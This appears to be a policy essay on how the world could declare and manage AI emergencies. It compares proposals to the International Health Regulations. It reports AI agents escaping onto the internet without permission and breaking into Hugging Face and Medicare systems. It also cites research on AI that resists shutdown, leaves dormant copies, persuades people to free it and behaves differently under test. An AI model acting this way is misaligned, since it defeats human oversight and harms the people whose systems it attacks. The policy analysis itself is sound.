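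China has not filled the gap. In May 2025 it promised WHO another $500 million over five years, but 林 reports that seventeen months later there was no public record of any payment. 林's article is critical of Beijing, and a missing public record does not prove that China paid nothing. The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) similarly reports that China is now the largest payer of compulsory dues but that its voluntary donations were still low in 2025.

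The United States still shares some health data. In 2026 PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, reviewed whether the country was still free of continuous measles transmission. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention submitted laboratory and epidemiological evidence for the review, according to Khaleej Times' *US loses measles-free status after 26 years amid rising cases, source says* (2026). PAHO concluded that the country had lost that status after 26 years, so American officials had supplied evidence that led to an embarrassing result. But PAHO has its own constitution and membership, and this review of a known disease took months. It is weaker evidence that Washington would quickly tell WHO in Geneva about a new disease.

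The United States also voted against a non-binding declaration on pandemic preparedness, which the UN General Assembly approved in the autumn of 2026 by 153 votes to three. The other two votes against came from Israel and Argentina, and New Zealand and Paraguay abstained.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025. Unlike the IHR, it is an ordinary treaty that binds only states that ratify it, and it needs sixty ratifications to take effect. Governments cannot sign it yet because they postponed the hardest part, an annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing.

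The dispute is older than COVID-19. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and Indonesia did not expect to be able to afford it. WHO's members settled that quarrel in 2011 with a framework for influenza, under which companies that receive samples sign contracts promising vaccines or other help. The new annex would set up a similar system for other dangerous pathogens.

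Under Article 12 of the Agreement, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 per cent of its production of relevant vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO during a pandemic emergency, as they were produced. It would donate at least 10 per cent of production and sell the rest of WHO's share at affordable prices. A factory producing 100 million doses a month would aim to set aside 20 million, at least 10 million of them free. Negotiators still have to define "participating manufacturer" in the annex.

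Negotiators first had to finish the annex by May 2026. On 1 May they admitted that they needed more time, in a WHO notice that Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reproduces, and the Assembly later gave them another year. Buder (2026), in *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement*, written for the German Konrad Adenauer Foundation, describes the two models that governments have been discussing since July:

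- Under the Africa Group's federated model, countries or regional institutions would keep their samples and raw genome data. A company that wanted access would have to accept conditions on its use of the data and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.
- The European Union's hybrid model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with different kinds of access for different users.

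Both models include a WHO-coordinated laboratory network, legally binding contracts, and a permanent identifier for each sample that would let people trace how others used it. The main disagreement is over when a company becomes bound. More than 80 countries submitted draft contracts in December 2025 that would bind a company as soon as it got access. The EU and other industrialised countries warned that strict contracts from the earliest stage would slow research, burden small companies and lead some users to avoid the system.

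Some governments argue that companies will get the genome data anyway, since laboratories often publish it. Pakistan, speaking for a group of countries when the ninth round opened, replied that availability somewhere is not the same as lawful and traceable access. "Countries will share rapidly and confidently when they can see what comes back," its delegate said (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). This argument about incentives is persuasive, but if a new virus reached a country outside the Agreement, such as the United States, laboratories there could still publish its genome and manufacturers could use it without signing anything.

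Trust is the larger obstacle. Nearly every regional bloc that spoke at the opening of the eighth round in September asked for contracts (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*). Ramesh Thakur, a former UN official who campaigns against the Agreement, compares it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which countries without nuclear weapons accepted firm limits in return for a vague promise of disarmament (*Pandemic Preparedness*, A Sense of Place Magazine, 2026). The comparison best fits an annex that requires immediate sharing but leaves benefits for later, which developing countries are trying to avoid.

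Negotiators had still not agreed on basic definitions in the autumn. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reports that the September round discussed what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, and that the draft left open whether to exclude influenza viruses. Delegations told him there was no reason to rush, given the stakes.

The ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Negotiators had made progress on sharing benefits within a legally binding system and on the role of laboratories, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026), an AFP report. They scheduled three more rounds for January, February and March 2027 and kept their May 2027 target.

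### An AI reporting system without the United States

WHO has lost American money and expertise, but it can still learn about an outbreak in Congo or China. An AI reporting system without the United States would lose many of its reports. American companies developed the models involved in the attack on Hugging Face, the Medicare intrusion and the break-ins that Anthropic and Google admitted. Even if every other country had joined an AI version of the IHR in 2025, no government with direct authority over those developers would have had an international duty to report the incidents.

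Such a system would still have some value, because members could pool evidence from victims and the EU could pass on what developers tell the AI Office, if its confidentiality rules allowed that. Companies based outside the EU must file those reports too, because they sell models in Europe. But the Medicare case shows that this would help little when an intrusion happens outside Europe and the victim doesn't notice it.

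The American government has preferred voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported. Trump described it as morally binding, according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. A good auditor might help a company find an incident sooner, but none of these measures requires anyone to tell a foreign government about it. In October Trump chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported. Clayton's office could become the contact point for other countries, though intelligence agencies tend to be cautious about what they share.

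### Whether opt-out rules would help

Opt-out rules are good at binding governments that have no strong opinion. The 2024 amendments bound 182 states less than sixteen months after the Assembly adopted them, while the Pandemic Agreement was still not open for signature eighteen months after its adoption. The comparison overstates the advantage of opt-out rules, because the amendments left out the sharing of samples and benefits, which is holding up the Agreement.

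Opt-out rules cannot bind a government that is determined to refuse. To opt out, the United States only had to send a letter before the deadline. Such rules may even increase opposition, since one American complaint was that officials could accept new duties without a Senate vote. No AI organisation has the Assembly's power to make opt-out rules. Governments would have to grant that power by ratifying a treaty, as they did with WHO's constitution in the 1940s.

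A sensible compromise would be to ratify the basic duty to report and use opt-out rules for technical details, such as the list of events that require an immediate report or the period within which officials treat incidents as related. These details will need frequent updating as AI systems develop, and few parliaments would want to vote on each change.

### What could play the part of vaccines

The pathogen bargain is possible because the country where a virus appears often lacks vaccines, and the country with the vaccine factories needs the virus. In AI, the United States has both the developers that know about an incident and most of the people who can fix it. Other countries have less to trade, mainly evidence from their own networks and access to their markets.

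They would want protection in return for that evidence. When investigators find how an agent escaped or broke into a system, every member could receive a description of the weakness, a way to check for it and a repair. Unlike vaccine doses, these cost almost nothing to copy, so rich countries would have little reason to hoard them. But attackers could also use the description until the weakness is repaired, so operators of hospitals and power grids might need to receive it before the public.

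Access to the strongest AI models for finding security flaws is scarcer, because it requires expensive computing. Developers could reserve a fixed share of capacity for countries without their own, much as manufacturers would reserve doses. But a model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. A developer could run the model itself and give the country only the results, although a government might not want a foreign company searching its hospital networks.

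Such a bargain might not need the US government to sign. Manufacturers would sign the planned health contracts directly with WHO, so an American drug company could take part even if its government stayed out of the agreement, unless the government forbade it. AI developers could likewise sign contracts with an international body, promising prompt incident reports in exchange for evidence from victims and a single reporting procedure accepted in many countries. A company that saw little benefit could refuse to sign, as Meta did with the EU's Code of Practice. Governments could then make reporting a condition of selling in their markets, which would work for the EU but much less well for a small country acting alone.

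## Proposals for declaring and managing a global AI emergency

Even if developers reported every incident, someone would still have to decide when one had become a global emergency. Lawyers, scientists and policy institutes have proposed several ways to decide this, some borrowed directly from the International Health Regulations (IHR). For now, only the UN Security Council could declare an AI emergency with binding force, and the United States or China could veto the decision.

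### Truby's plan for the United Nations

The proposal closest to the IHR comes from Jon Truby, who works on AI law at the National University of Singapore. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published in TIME in December 2025, Truby defines an AI emergency as an extraordinary event that results from the development, use or malfunction of AI, risks severe harm across borders and is too much for any one country to handle. The definition includes events in which officials only suspect AI involvement, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security breach.

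Truby keeps the word "extraordinary" from the IHR but requires severe cross-border harm instead of the spread of disease. He also requires that the event exceed one country's capacity. This is stricter than the IHR, which can apply to an outbreak that a country is handling well but others still need to know about. It also makes a declaration an admission of weakness, which governments like to avoid. It is unclear whose capacity counts. A failure in hospital software might overwhelm Kenya's technicians but not America's, so it would be fairer to ask whether the affected countries can cope.

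Truby wants governments to agree on triggers and a basic severity scale, and to name a global co-ordinator who can quickly convene technical experts, police and disaster specialists. Countries and companies would exchange essential reports within minutes. Officials would warn the public through authenticated analogue channels such as radio, in case people could not trust online information. They would also have a list of containment measures ready, such as slowing high-risk AI services or running critical infrastructure by hand.

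Truby takes the power to declare an emergency from the IHR, rapid notification from the nuclear accident treaties, and round-the-clock contact points from cybercrime law. He also cites telecommunications agreements that let relief workers switch on satellite equipment quickly. He would put the system in the UN, without creating a new agency, so that it included countries outside the main alliances and gave technical help to those with little AI expertise. He leaves governments to set the thresholds and choose the co-ordinator, and they would probably disagree most over those two points.

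Truby also draws on disaster law. The UN General Assembly has committed to finishing a treaty on protecting people in disasters by the end of 2027, according to RSIS's *International Disaster Law* (2026). The draft articles, written by the UN's International Law Commission, would require a state to seek outside help when a disaster clearly exceeds its capacity, much as in Truby's test. But the draft defines a disaster by the suffering or damage it has already caused, so it would do little to help officials stop an AI system before it did harm.

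The Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose* summarises a later article by Truby about an AI system that can outthink any human team and resists being shut down. Truby asks who could legitimately negotiate with the system for humanity, and proposes a UN-backed framework with agreed warning signs, shutdown measures and a single authorised channel for communicating with it. A single channel would prevent governments and companies from making the system conflicting offers. It would have to include the developer's engineers, who might be the only people able to reach the system.

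### Plans that start with national authorities

In September 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, issued a statement in Venice about catastrophes from loss of control or malicious use of AI. The signatories, who included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, wanted each country to set up an authority to detect and respond to domestic AI incidents. Those authorities would then write a global contingency plan together and agree on tripwires, which are warning signs in a model that require a response. An international body would bring the authorities together and ensure that states adopted minimum precautions.

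This proposal resembles the IHR's core capacities more than the declaration of a global health emergency (PHEIC), because it gives no single official the power to raise a global alarm. A model can cross a tripwire before anyone is harmed, which is the main advantage over a criterion based on damage. But the developer usually runs the tests, so the authorities might not know that a model had crossed a tripwire.

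A 2026 report by The Future Society, which helped develop the eight tests for AI incidents, argues that existing ways of sharing information about such risks and responding to them are inadequate. It proposes six pillars of cross-border incident infrastructure, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure*. The tests by Gomez and colleagues could provide the trigger for a cross-border response. Any government could apply them itself and warn others, so this part of the system would not have to wait for a new institution.

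China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security as a possible national disaster alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, according to The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site. National guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response. The Strategist calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level, and recommends that Australia add such incidents to its own crisis framework.

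The plan's link to public health is historical, since China built much of its modern emergency planning after SARS. Chinese officials decide when the plan applies, and it doesn't require them to warn other governments. Its severity levels could still be useful abroad. For example, Beijing and Washington could agree to call each other on their planned incident line about any incident above a certain level on either country's scale.

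### An emergency committee with stronger powers

In *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) name the IHR Emergency Committee as the precedent for an international AI response. The response would cover catastrophic or strategic risks that no country could manage alone, such as a failure that paralysed energy, transport or finance in several countries. Once such a risk was identified, governments would jointly suspend dangerous experiments, halt the deployment of a model or freeze financial flows. They find that no existing international mechanism could do this quickly.

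The Emergency Committee is a weak precedent for such measures because it only gives advice and cannot close a laboratory or stop a payment. UN sanctions are a closer model for freezing money, but the Security Council imposes them. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh suggest that international conventions could gradually create binding duties, so the stronger powers would depend on states ratifying those conventions.

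The report proposes giving the job of declaring and managing an AI emergency to a UN platform, built around the UN's digital office and mandated by the General Assembly. Experts would discuss routine risks regularly, and state representatives or heads of government would consult on critical ones. The UN's broad membership matters because so few countries have had a say in AI governance. Only seven of the 193 UN members took part in all seven major AI governance initiatives of recent years, and 118 took part in none, according to UN figures cited in the report. But heads of government are slower to assemble than a committee of experts, and more likely to consider an ally's interests.

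The report also suggests the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale as a model for classifying risks. Officials use it to rate nuclear events from 0 to 7, so they can tell the public that an accident is serious without calling it a catastrophe. The IHR have no such intermediate level.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

In the Chatham House paper *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on binding AI rules until something goes badly wrong. The United States prefers to shield its companies from regulation, and China cannot accept outsiders inspecting confidential model weights. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore recommend drafting agreements now so that states could adopt them quickly after a crisis, though they admit that this is second-best.

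One proposed model for drafting an AI emergency agreement in advance is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which phases down a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft was ready years before other governments were willing to accept it. An AI draft would settle the main obligations, the wording and the means of enforcement before an emergency. It would come in modules, so that states could use one set of measures for a biological weapon and another for a financial crash.

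Wilkinson and colleagues describe possible AI emergencies, such as financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures, but do not offer a single definition. They propose agreeing beforehand on "red lines" that would activate particular protocols. Each government would also define conditions that automatically give it temporary powers, such as demanding data or restricting an AI service, subject to scrutiny by courts and the public. Safety institutes would become formal authorities in a crisis, and teams of their experts would deploy across borders, as WHO's teams do. Wilkinson and colleagues would start with allied countries, which already trust one another with intelligence. This is practical, but it might leave out China, and with it many of the leading models.

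The historical evidence for drafting rules before an emergency is fairly good. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986, states adopted treaties on notification and assistance within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had already published guidelines on both subjects. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day but led to few new international rules, because no institution had jurisdiction or a plan ready. COVID-19 was far worse, but states still have not finished the Pandemic Agreement.

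Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises produce lasting rules when the cause is clear, experts are trusted, institutions already exist, and all the major powers suffer about equally. An AI emergency could easily fail to meet the last condition if, for instance, an American model did most of its damage in Africa. In 2026, within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in becoming public, the United States had agreed to an incident line with China and a voluntary accord with its own companies, but it had taken on no binding international duty. Crises may change less than Wilkinson and colleagues hope, or the break-in may have done too little harm to count as a crisis.

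### Who could declare an emergency today

*The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a humanitarian worker's article on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats the question of who decides as an institutional problem rather than a technical one. Existing institutions could declare only some kinds of AI emergency. If someone released a virus designed with AI, WHO's Director-General could declare a PHEIC, because the IHR cover outbreaks whatever their origin. For a market crash, Wilkinson and colleagues suggest extending the crisis arrangements of the Financial Stability Board, which co-ordinates financial regulators. Neither WHO nor the Board would be responsible if an AI agent attacked hospitals, ports and power stations.

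The UN Secretary-General could speak about an AI emergency immediately. Article 99 of the UN Charter lets the Secretary-General bring any matter that may threaten international peace and security to the Security Council, but not declare an emergency or give states orders. In 2021, António Guterres proposed an "emergency platform" to bring governments and other organisations together during global shocks. In the 2024 Pact for the Future, member states asked him only to consider ways of strengthening the UN's response within its existing authority.

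The Secretary-General would also depend on others for evidence. The job of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to assess existing research, not to investigate incidents. No state can veto a letter under Article 99, but a permanent member of the Council can veto any resolution that follows. Guterres invoked the article over Gaza in December 2023, and two days later the United States vetoed a resolution demanding a ceasefire. The permanent members can also block a Secretary-General's reappointment.

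The Security Council has the strongest legal basis for acting in an AI emergency. Under Article 39 it can determine that a situation threatens the peace, and under Article 41 it can order all states to interrupt economic relations and communications. The threat does not have to be a war. In September 2014 the Council unanimously called the Ebola epidemic in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. It can also set up investigations, although a determined government could still withhold a company's records.

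But the United States, China, Russia, France and Britain can each veto a Security Council decision. A permanent member must abstain from some votes on disputes to which it is a party, but not from votes on binding measures, so the United States could veto a resolution about an American developer. Disagreements can also delay action without a veto. The Council did not adopt a resolution on COVID-19 until 1 July 2020, five months after WHO's declaration, partly because the United States and China disagreed over whether to mention WHO. If a veto blocked action, nine Council members or a majority of UN members could call an emergency session of the General Assembly within 24 hours. The Assembly could declare an emergency and recommend measures, but it could not compel any state to take them.

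The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, set up at the start of 2025, has no power to declare an AI emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues think it could write protocols for cross-border AI incidents without waiting for a treaty. It could also keep a list of national contact points and run exercises. However, it has no right to companies' data. Wilkinson and colleagues also warn that the UN is cutting its spending and lacks the speed and technical capacity to keep up with AI. No government has a formal veto over the office's daily work, but member states control its mandate and budget.

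The network of safety institutes has more of the necessary expertise. Its members test models together, and some get early access through agreements with developers. But the network has no treaty and no power to declare an emergency, and its access depends on goodwill. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, expects voluntary information-sharing between AI companies and the US government to be insufficient once the companies have more to lose from transparency. A government can also silence its own institute, as the US government has done with its testing centre.

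A new body could have whatever powers its members gave it. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) call for an international AI agency because they don't want a few companies or powerful states to decide the technology's future. They were responding partly to a proposal that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just made for a forum led by the United States. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Each of these bodies would attract some of the governments whose evidence it needed and put off others.

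A treaty could give a new body a right to reports and inspections, but only from states that ratified it. Even with American and Soviet support, the IAEA took three and a half years to go from President Eisenhower's proposal in 1953 to a treaty in force. The General Assembly could create a weaker body much faster, and no state could veto it. It could have a director, an expert committee and the power to declare an emergency, though the declaration would have no legal consequences. A PHEIC also relies mainly on publicity and non-binding advice, so this would be less of a handicap than it sounds. But the Assembly could not require states to notify the body of incidents, so the director might lack the information needed to declare an emergency.

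For now, the most effective declaration would probably be a joint statement by the United States and China. The two governments could question most of the leading developers, and companies in either country would find it hard to ignore both governments. Other countries would have no say in the statement, and the two governments would not issue one if either blamed the other.

### What the recommendations could contain

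The tests that the Director-General applies to temporary recommendations, such as whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well, would suit AI too. The three-month limit would not, because the facts of an AI incident can change within hours, so seven days, with the option of renewal, seems more sensible. An AI version of temporary recommendations might, as an illustration, read like this:

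- The developer's home state should have the company stop the systems involved, keep all their records, and report to the co-ordinator every twelve hours. It should also admit an international technical team.
- States with affected computers should disconnect them, copy the evidence before making repairs, run essential services by hand where necessary, and share the intruder's technical traces with every other state.
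- States that host cloud companies should ask them to search for those traces and suspend matching accounts once a person has checked the match.
- All other states should warn hospitals, banks and power companies, staff their contact points around the clock, and use public channels that people can verify.
- No state should block every AI service from the developer's country, or treat the incident as an attack by that country's government without evidence.

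The last recommendation corresponds to WHO's advice against travel bans. A general block might also cut off hospitals that relied on an unaffected model.

None of these recommendations would be binding, but governments could use powers they already have to carry some of them out. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, for example, the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the provider if it refuses.

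### An imagined 72 hours

Suppose states have agreed on a co-ordinator, an expert committee and national contact points. Engineers at a Portuguese water company find an intruder trying thousands of ways into the pump controls and leaving notes for other copies of itself. They switch the pumps to manual operation and call the national cyber agency. Five hours later, a hospital group in Kenya finds the same notes. Nobody has proved that AI is responsible, but a credible suspicion is enough under Truby's definition. Both countries notify the co-ordinator within six hours of the first discovery.

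At hour 8 the co-ordinator sends the traces to every contact point and asks governments that host frontier developers to have those companies search their logs. At hour 19 a Californian company finds a match in one of its training runs and stops the run. But some of the agents are also working through stolen customer accounts on the company's public service, where they look like ordinary users. The company tells the US government at hour 22, and officials take nine hours to clear a reply. That is faster than many health notifications and just within a 24-hour deadline.

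The co-ordinator consults the three governments. Portugal and Kenya want a declaration, while the United States argues that this is an ordinary cyber incident that its company has under control. The IHR allow 48 hours to settle such a disagreement, which here would last until hour 79. A system for AI emergencies would need a much shorter limit, perhaps six hours. At hour 37 the co-ordinator declares an emergency without American agreement and before the committee has met. This goes further than WHO's Ebola declaration in May 2026, when the affected governments had agreed. The company had stopped the training run 18 hours earlier, because the co-ordinator circulated the traces without waiting for a declaration.

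The company then suspends about 2,000 suspicious accounts, and the attacks slow down. At hour 46 a government that has had no intrusions blocks all American AI services. Two of its hospitals lose a program, unrelated to the incident, that helps doctors read scans. The co-ordinator asks the government to give its reasons within a day.

The committee meets by video at hour 52. Members who have a financial interest in the company or its competitors do not vote. Some members want the company to shut down its whole public service. Others point out that ambulance dispatchers in several countries use it. By eight votes to four, the committee advises suspending only the features that let agents act on the internet, and the co-ordinator publishes the vote and the arguments. The company disables those features for new customers immediately but gives existing ones a day to prepare. American officials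 are unhappy about the delay but are not sure they can legally forbid it.

At hour 72 nobody has seen a new intrusion for twenty hours. The recommendations have more than five days left to run, and the co-ordinator keeps them in force because the agents may have left hidden programs on computers that nobody has checked.

In 2026 the Portuguese and Kenyan agencies might still have found each other, perhaps through FIRST, a worldwide association of incident response teams. But no international official would have had the job of asking the US government whether an American company was responsible.

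## Where the comparison with disease outbreaks fails

The International Health Regulations (IHR) cover any hazard to health, but they were designed mainly for epidemics. Epidemics usually take days or weeks to cross a border, doctors can identify most of them with a test, and almost every government wants to stop them. An AI emergency might have none of these features, though in a few respects it would be easier to deal with than a virus.

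### Hours instead of days

Under the IHR, a government can take three days to assess and report an urgent event. It can then spend two more days disputing with the Director-General whether the event is an emergency, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Ebola and International Health Regulations* explains. By comparison, the WannaCry ransomware reached 100 countries in one day.

Some AI failures could be faster still. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that they may happen too fast for people to decide how to respond. One of his examples is a group of AI agents that compete for a resource, such as electricity or the ready money that markets depend on, and use it up before anyone can intervene.

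The incidents of 2026 were much slower. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission about six weeks before they entered Hugging Face. People had time to act but did not understand what they were seeing. For failures that do take minutes, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic controls installed beforehand, like the rules that halt trading on a stock exchange or the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor. He would use them for accidents. If an AI system were deliberately resisting control, he would have officials authorise harsher measures step by step, because the system would adapt to each one.

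Circuit-breakers leave an international director little to do in the first hours. Wilkinson and colleagues report that in 2017 an independent researcher stopped WannaCry by the evening of the first day by buying a web domain. Some British hospital trusts had shut down their own computers because central advice had not come early enough. A declaration would matter more in the following days, when governments have to decide how long to keep systems off and when it is safe to restart them.

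### Evidence that only companies hold

When a hospital hides an outbreak, patients and relatives still know about it, but an AI developer can be the only one who knows about its own accident. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) is a RAND study of emergencies in which human oversight fails to constrain an AI system. It found that detection depends on developers' own tests before release and their monitoring afterwards, with little outside checking. Even an honest developer can miss a warning sign, because a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

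Governments already require private clinics and laboratories to report certain diseases, so private ownership is not a barrier in itself. Somani and colleagues want governments to consider a similar duty for AI risks and incidents, and to set up protected channels for developers' employees. Victims also hold evidence. Hugging Face, for example, relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July intruder, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

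Unlike a doctor who reports cholera, a developer that reports an escaped agent is admitting its own failure. It may also not know there is anything to report. The institute ran exercises in April and June 2025 about an emergency at an AI laboratory, and concluded that existing monitoring lagged well behind what models could do. A government would therefore need the right to examine a developer's records without waiting for a report.

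### Dangers that governments may want to keep

Several governments want AI systems that can break into an enemy's networks, whereas no government wants a cholera outbreak. A government that lost control of such a system would have to reveal the weapon to report the accident. Wilkinson and colleagues observe that rival powers cannot trust each other to limit military capabilities. RAND has run exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence), in which participants play senior US National Security Council officials responding to an AI crisis. Officials in that position would probably consider what a rival might learn from a warning before sending one.

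Military secrecy also hinders the reporting of disease outbreaks, as the Soviet lies about anthrax in Sverdlovsk showed. The IHR require a state to report an event whatever its origin, but not to explain what the laboratory was for. A state could similarly report that an AI agent was loose, what it was attacking and how to block it, without revealing who had built it or why. The 1986 treaty on nuclear accidents goes further by making reports about nuclear weapons voluntary.

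None of this would persuade an attacker to report an attack in progress, but the victims could still report it. The body that raises the alarm should therefore be able to declare an emergency without naming a culprit. Otherwise an argument over blame could delay a warning that everyone else needs.

### Two countries with most of the developers

The next epidemic could begin in any country and spread to any other, so each government has a selfish reason to accept a duty to report. In AI the duty would fall mostly on the United States and China, where most leading developers are, while other countries would mainly receive warnings. The United States has already left WHO, even though the mutual benefit is easier to see there.

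The two governments still have reasons to co-operate. Their own networks are among the most attractive targets, and the main victim of OpenAI's agents in July was a company based in New York. China is also preparing for emergencies at home. Its cybersecurity standards committee issued a guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). These interests could lead the United States and China to exchange warnings, but they give neither government much reason to warn Kenya.

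### How countries responded to the Grok images

In early 2026, governments had to respond to harm that one company's AI tool was doing almost everywhere. In late December 2025, users of the social network X had begun asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle 2026) cites a count of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images among those Grok produced.

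Governments reacted quickly. By about 5 January, the European Commission had condemned the images, the British media regulator Ofcom had demanded an explanation, and French ministers had complained to prosecutors, according to UNN's *European Commission and UK demand explanations from X over AI-generated sexualized images*. Ofcom gave X until 9 January to reply and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*).

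Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* reports that Malaysia and Indonesia banned Grok, Brazil's chief prosecutor called on X to stop the images within five days, French police raided X's Paris offices, and California's attorney general sent a formal demand to stop. The Commission ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok until the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*.

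xAI then stopped Grok from making such images in the places where they were illegal, so users elsewhere could carry on. No regulator could prevent that. Britain's Online Safety Act, for instance, protects people in the United Kingdom and does not require a platform to restrict what people see in other countries.

Just Security blames this failure on infrastructure rather than political will, since child sexual abuse material is illegal everywhere, so the case should have been easy. It proposes that national AI safety institutes, including China's, commit to exchanging data within 24 to 48 hours when an AI harm crosses borders. Governments would also commit to a minimum response that all of them could manage.

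Faster data would have changed little here, because the images were public and regulators knew about them within days. They lacked a way to make xAI switch the function off everywhere. The American government, which had the most influence over the company, was divided or hostile. Several senators asked Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores, but Sarah Rogers, a State Department official, accused Britain of considering a "Russia-style X ban", according to City AM's *Ofcom investigation launched into Grok AI deepfakes on X*. This looks like a lack of political will in Washington. An international recommendation to disable the function worldwide would not have bound xAI, but it would have given every government the same demand to make.

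The legal response came much later than the first warnings. Ofcom (2026) was still giving updates on its investigation in October. The EU's ban on tools that undress people took effect in the first week of December, eleven months after the images spread.

### No laboratory test for a dangerous system

Laboratories on different continents can test a blood sample for Ebola and expect the same result, but no comparable test shows that an AI system is dangerous. Somani and colleagues found no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control, or on the best warning signs. Companies' safety frameworks also set no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response.

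Health authorities often act before a test exists. When WHO issued its SARS alert in March 2003, nobody had identified the virus, and doctors recognised cases by fever, breathing trouble and recent travel or contact. A test can also mislead, as in Congo in 2026, when the laboratory in Bunia was testing for the wrong Ebola virus.

Researchers are trying to write equivalent definitions for AI. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) grades loss of control by severity and duration, from "deviation" to "bounded" to "strict". The Institute for Security and Technology has warning levels ranging from normal operation to a fundamental breakdown of control.

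Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, avoid the need for exact counts by sorting each type of AI incident into one of six phases, such as "rare occurrence", "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated". Health agencies did the same with COVID-19 when case numbers were unreliable. The researchers tested the method on self-driving cars, where California's compulsory collision reports provide a check. Public reports of 75 incidents arrived 170 days late on average, and statistical models alone could not determine the phase. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a panel of experts using the models could do so. As a warning about such judgements, they note that the AI Incident Database wrote in a blog post that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model", and that the Guardian described the post as a study four days later.

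A definition based on conduct would be the easiest to apply. Investigators can establish from records that an agent entered a computer without permission, much as a doctor can confirm a fever. Judging whether a model is dangerous before it has done anything wrong is far harder. Gomez and colleagues avoid that judgement in their proposed triggers for acting before any harm occurs, which rely on events a developer can observe, such as the theft of a model's weights.

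### Harms with no outbreak date

An epidemic has a first patient, even if investigators never find them, but there is no first case when a chatbot slowly makes many users more dependent or deluded. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call such harms "standing conditions". They cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude that found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in 1,000. The rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but no one could have picked a particular day to declare an outbreak.

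The IHR do have a tool for persistent risks. Nannini and Burci (2024) report in *Standing Recommendations under the International Health Regulations (2005)* that the Director-General ended the COVID-19 and mpox emergencies in May 2023, then issued standing recommendations that August on managing both diseases over the long term. A co-ordinator for AI could use the same tool for chatbot harms and save the emergency procedure for a sudden rise in them.

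To notice a rise in gradual harm, somebody must be able to compare figures from different companies. OpenAI now counts users who show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, while Anthropic counts conversations that might disempower people. These categories overlap but do not match, so nobody can add the figures together. Gomez and colleagues want companies to agree on common categories first, as banks did before regulators could monitor their losses. Until then, ordinary product regulators are better placed than an emergency body to deal with gradual harm.

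### Warnings that an attacker can read

Unlike a virus, an AI agent with internet access can read a WHO bulletin, and so can criminals. A notice describing how an agent broke into a hospital would help defenders block the attack but also help others repeat it. If the agent were not yet contained, it might change its methods. Gruetzemacher adds that a contained system could leave dormant copies on other devices, or try to persuade people to release it, and start again once they relaxed the controls.

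Computer security experts already manage part of this problem by telling the software's maker about a flaw first and publishing it only when a repair is ready. But this arrangement also depends on users installing the repair. When the WannaCry attack began in May 2017, many organisations, including parts of Britain's health service, had not installed the repair Microsoft had released two months earlier, so keeping the flaw secret for longer would not have helped them.

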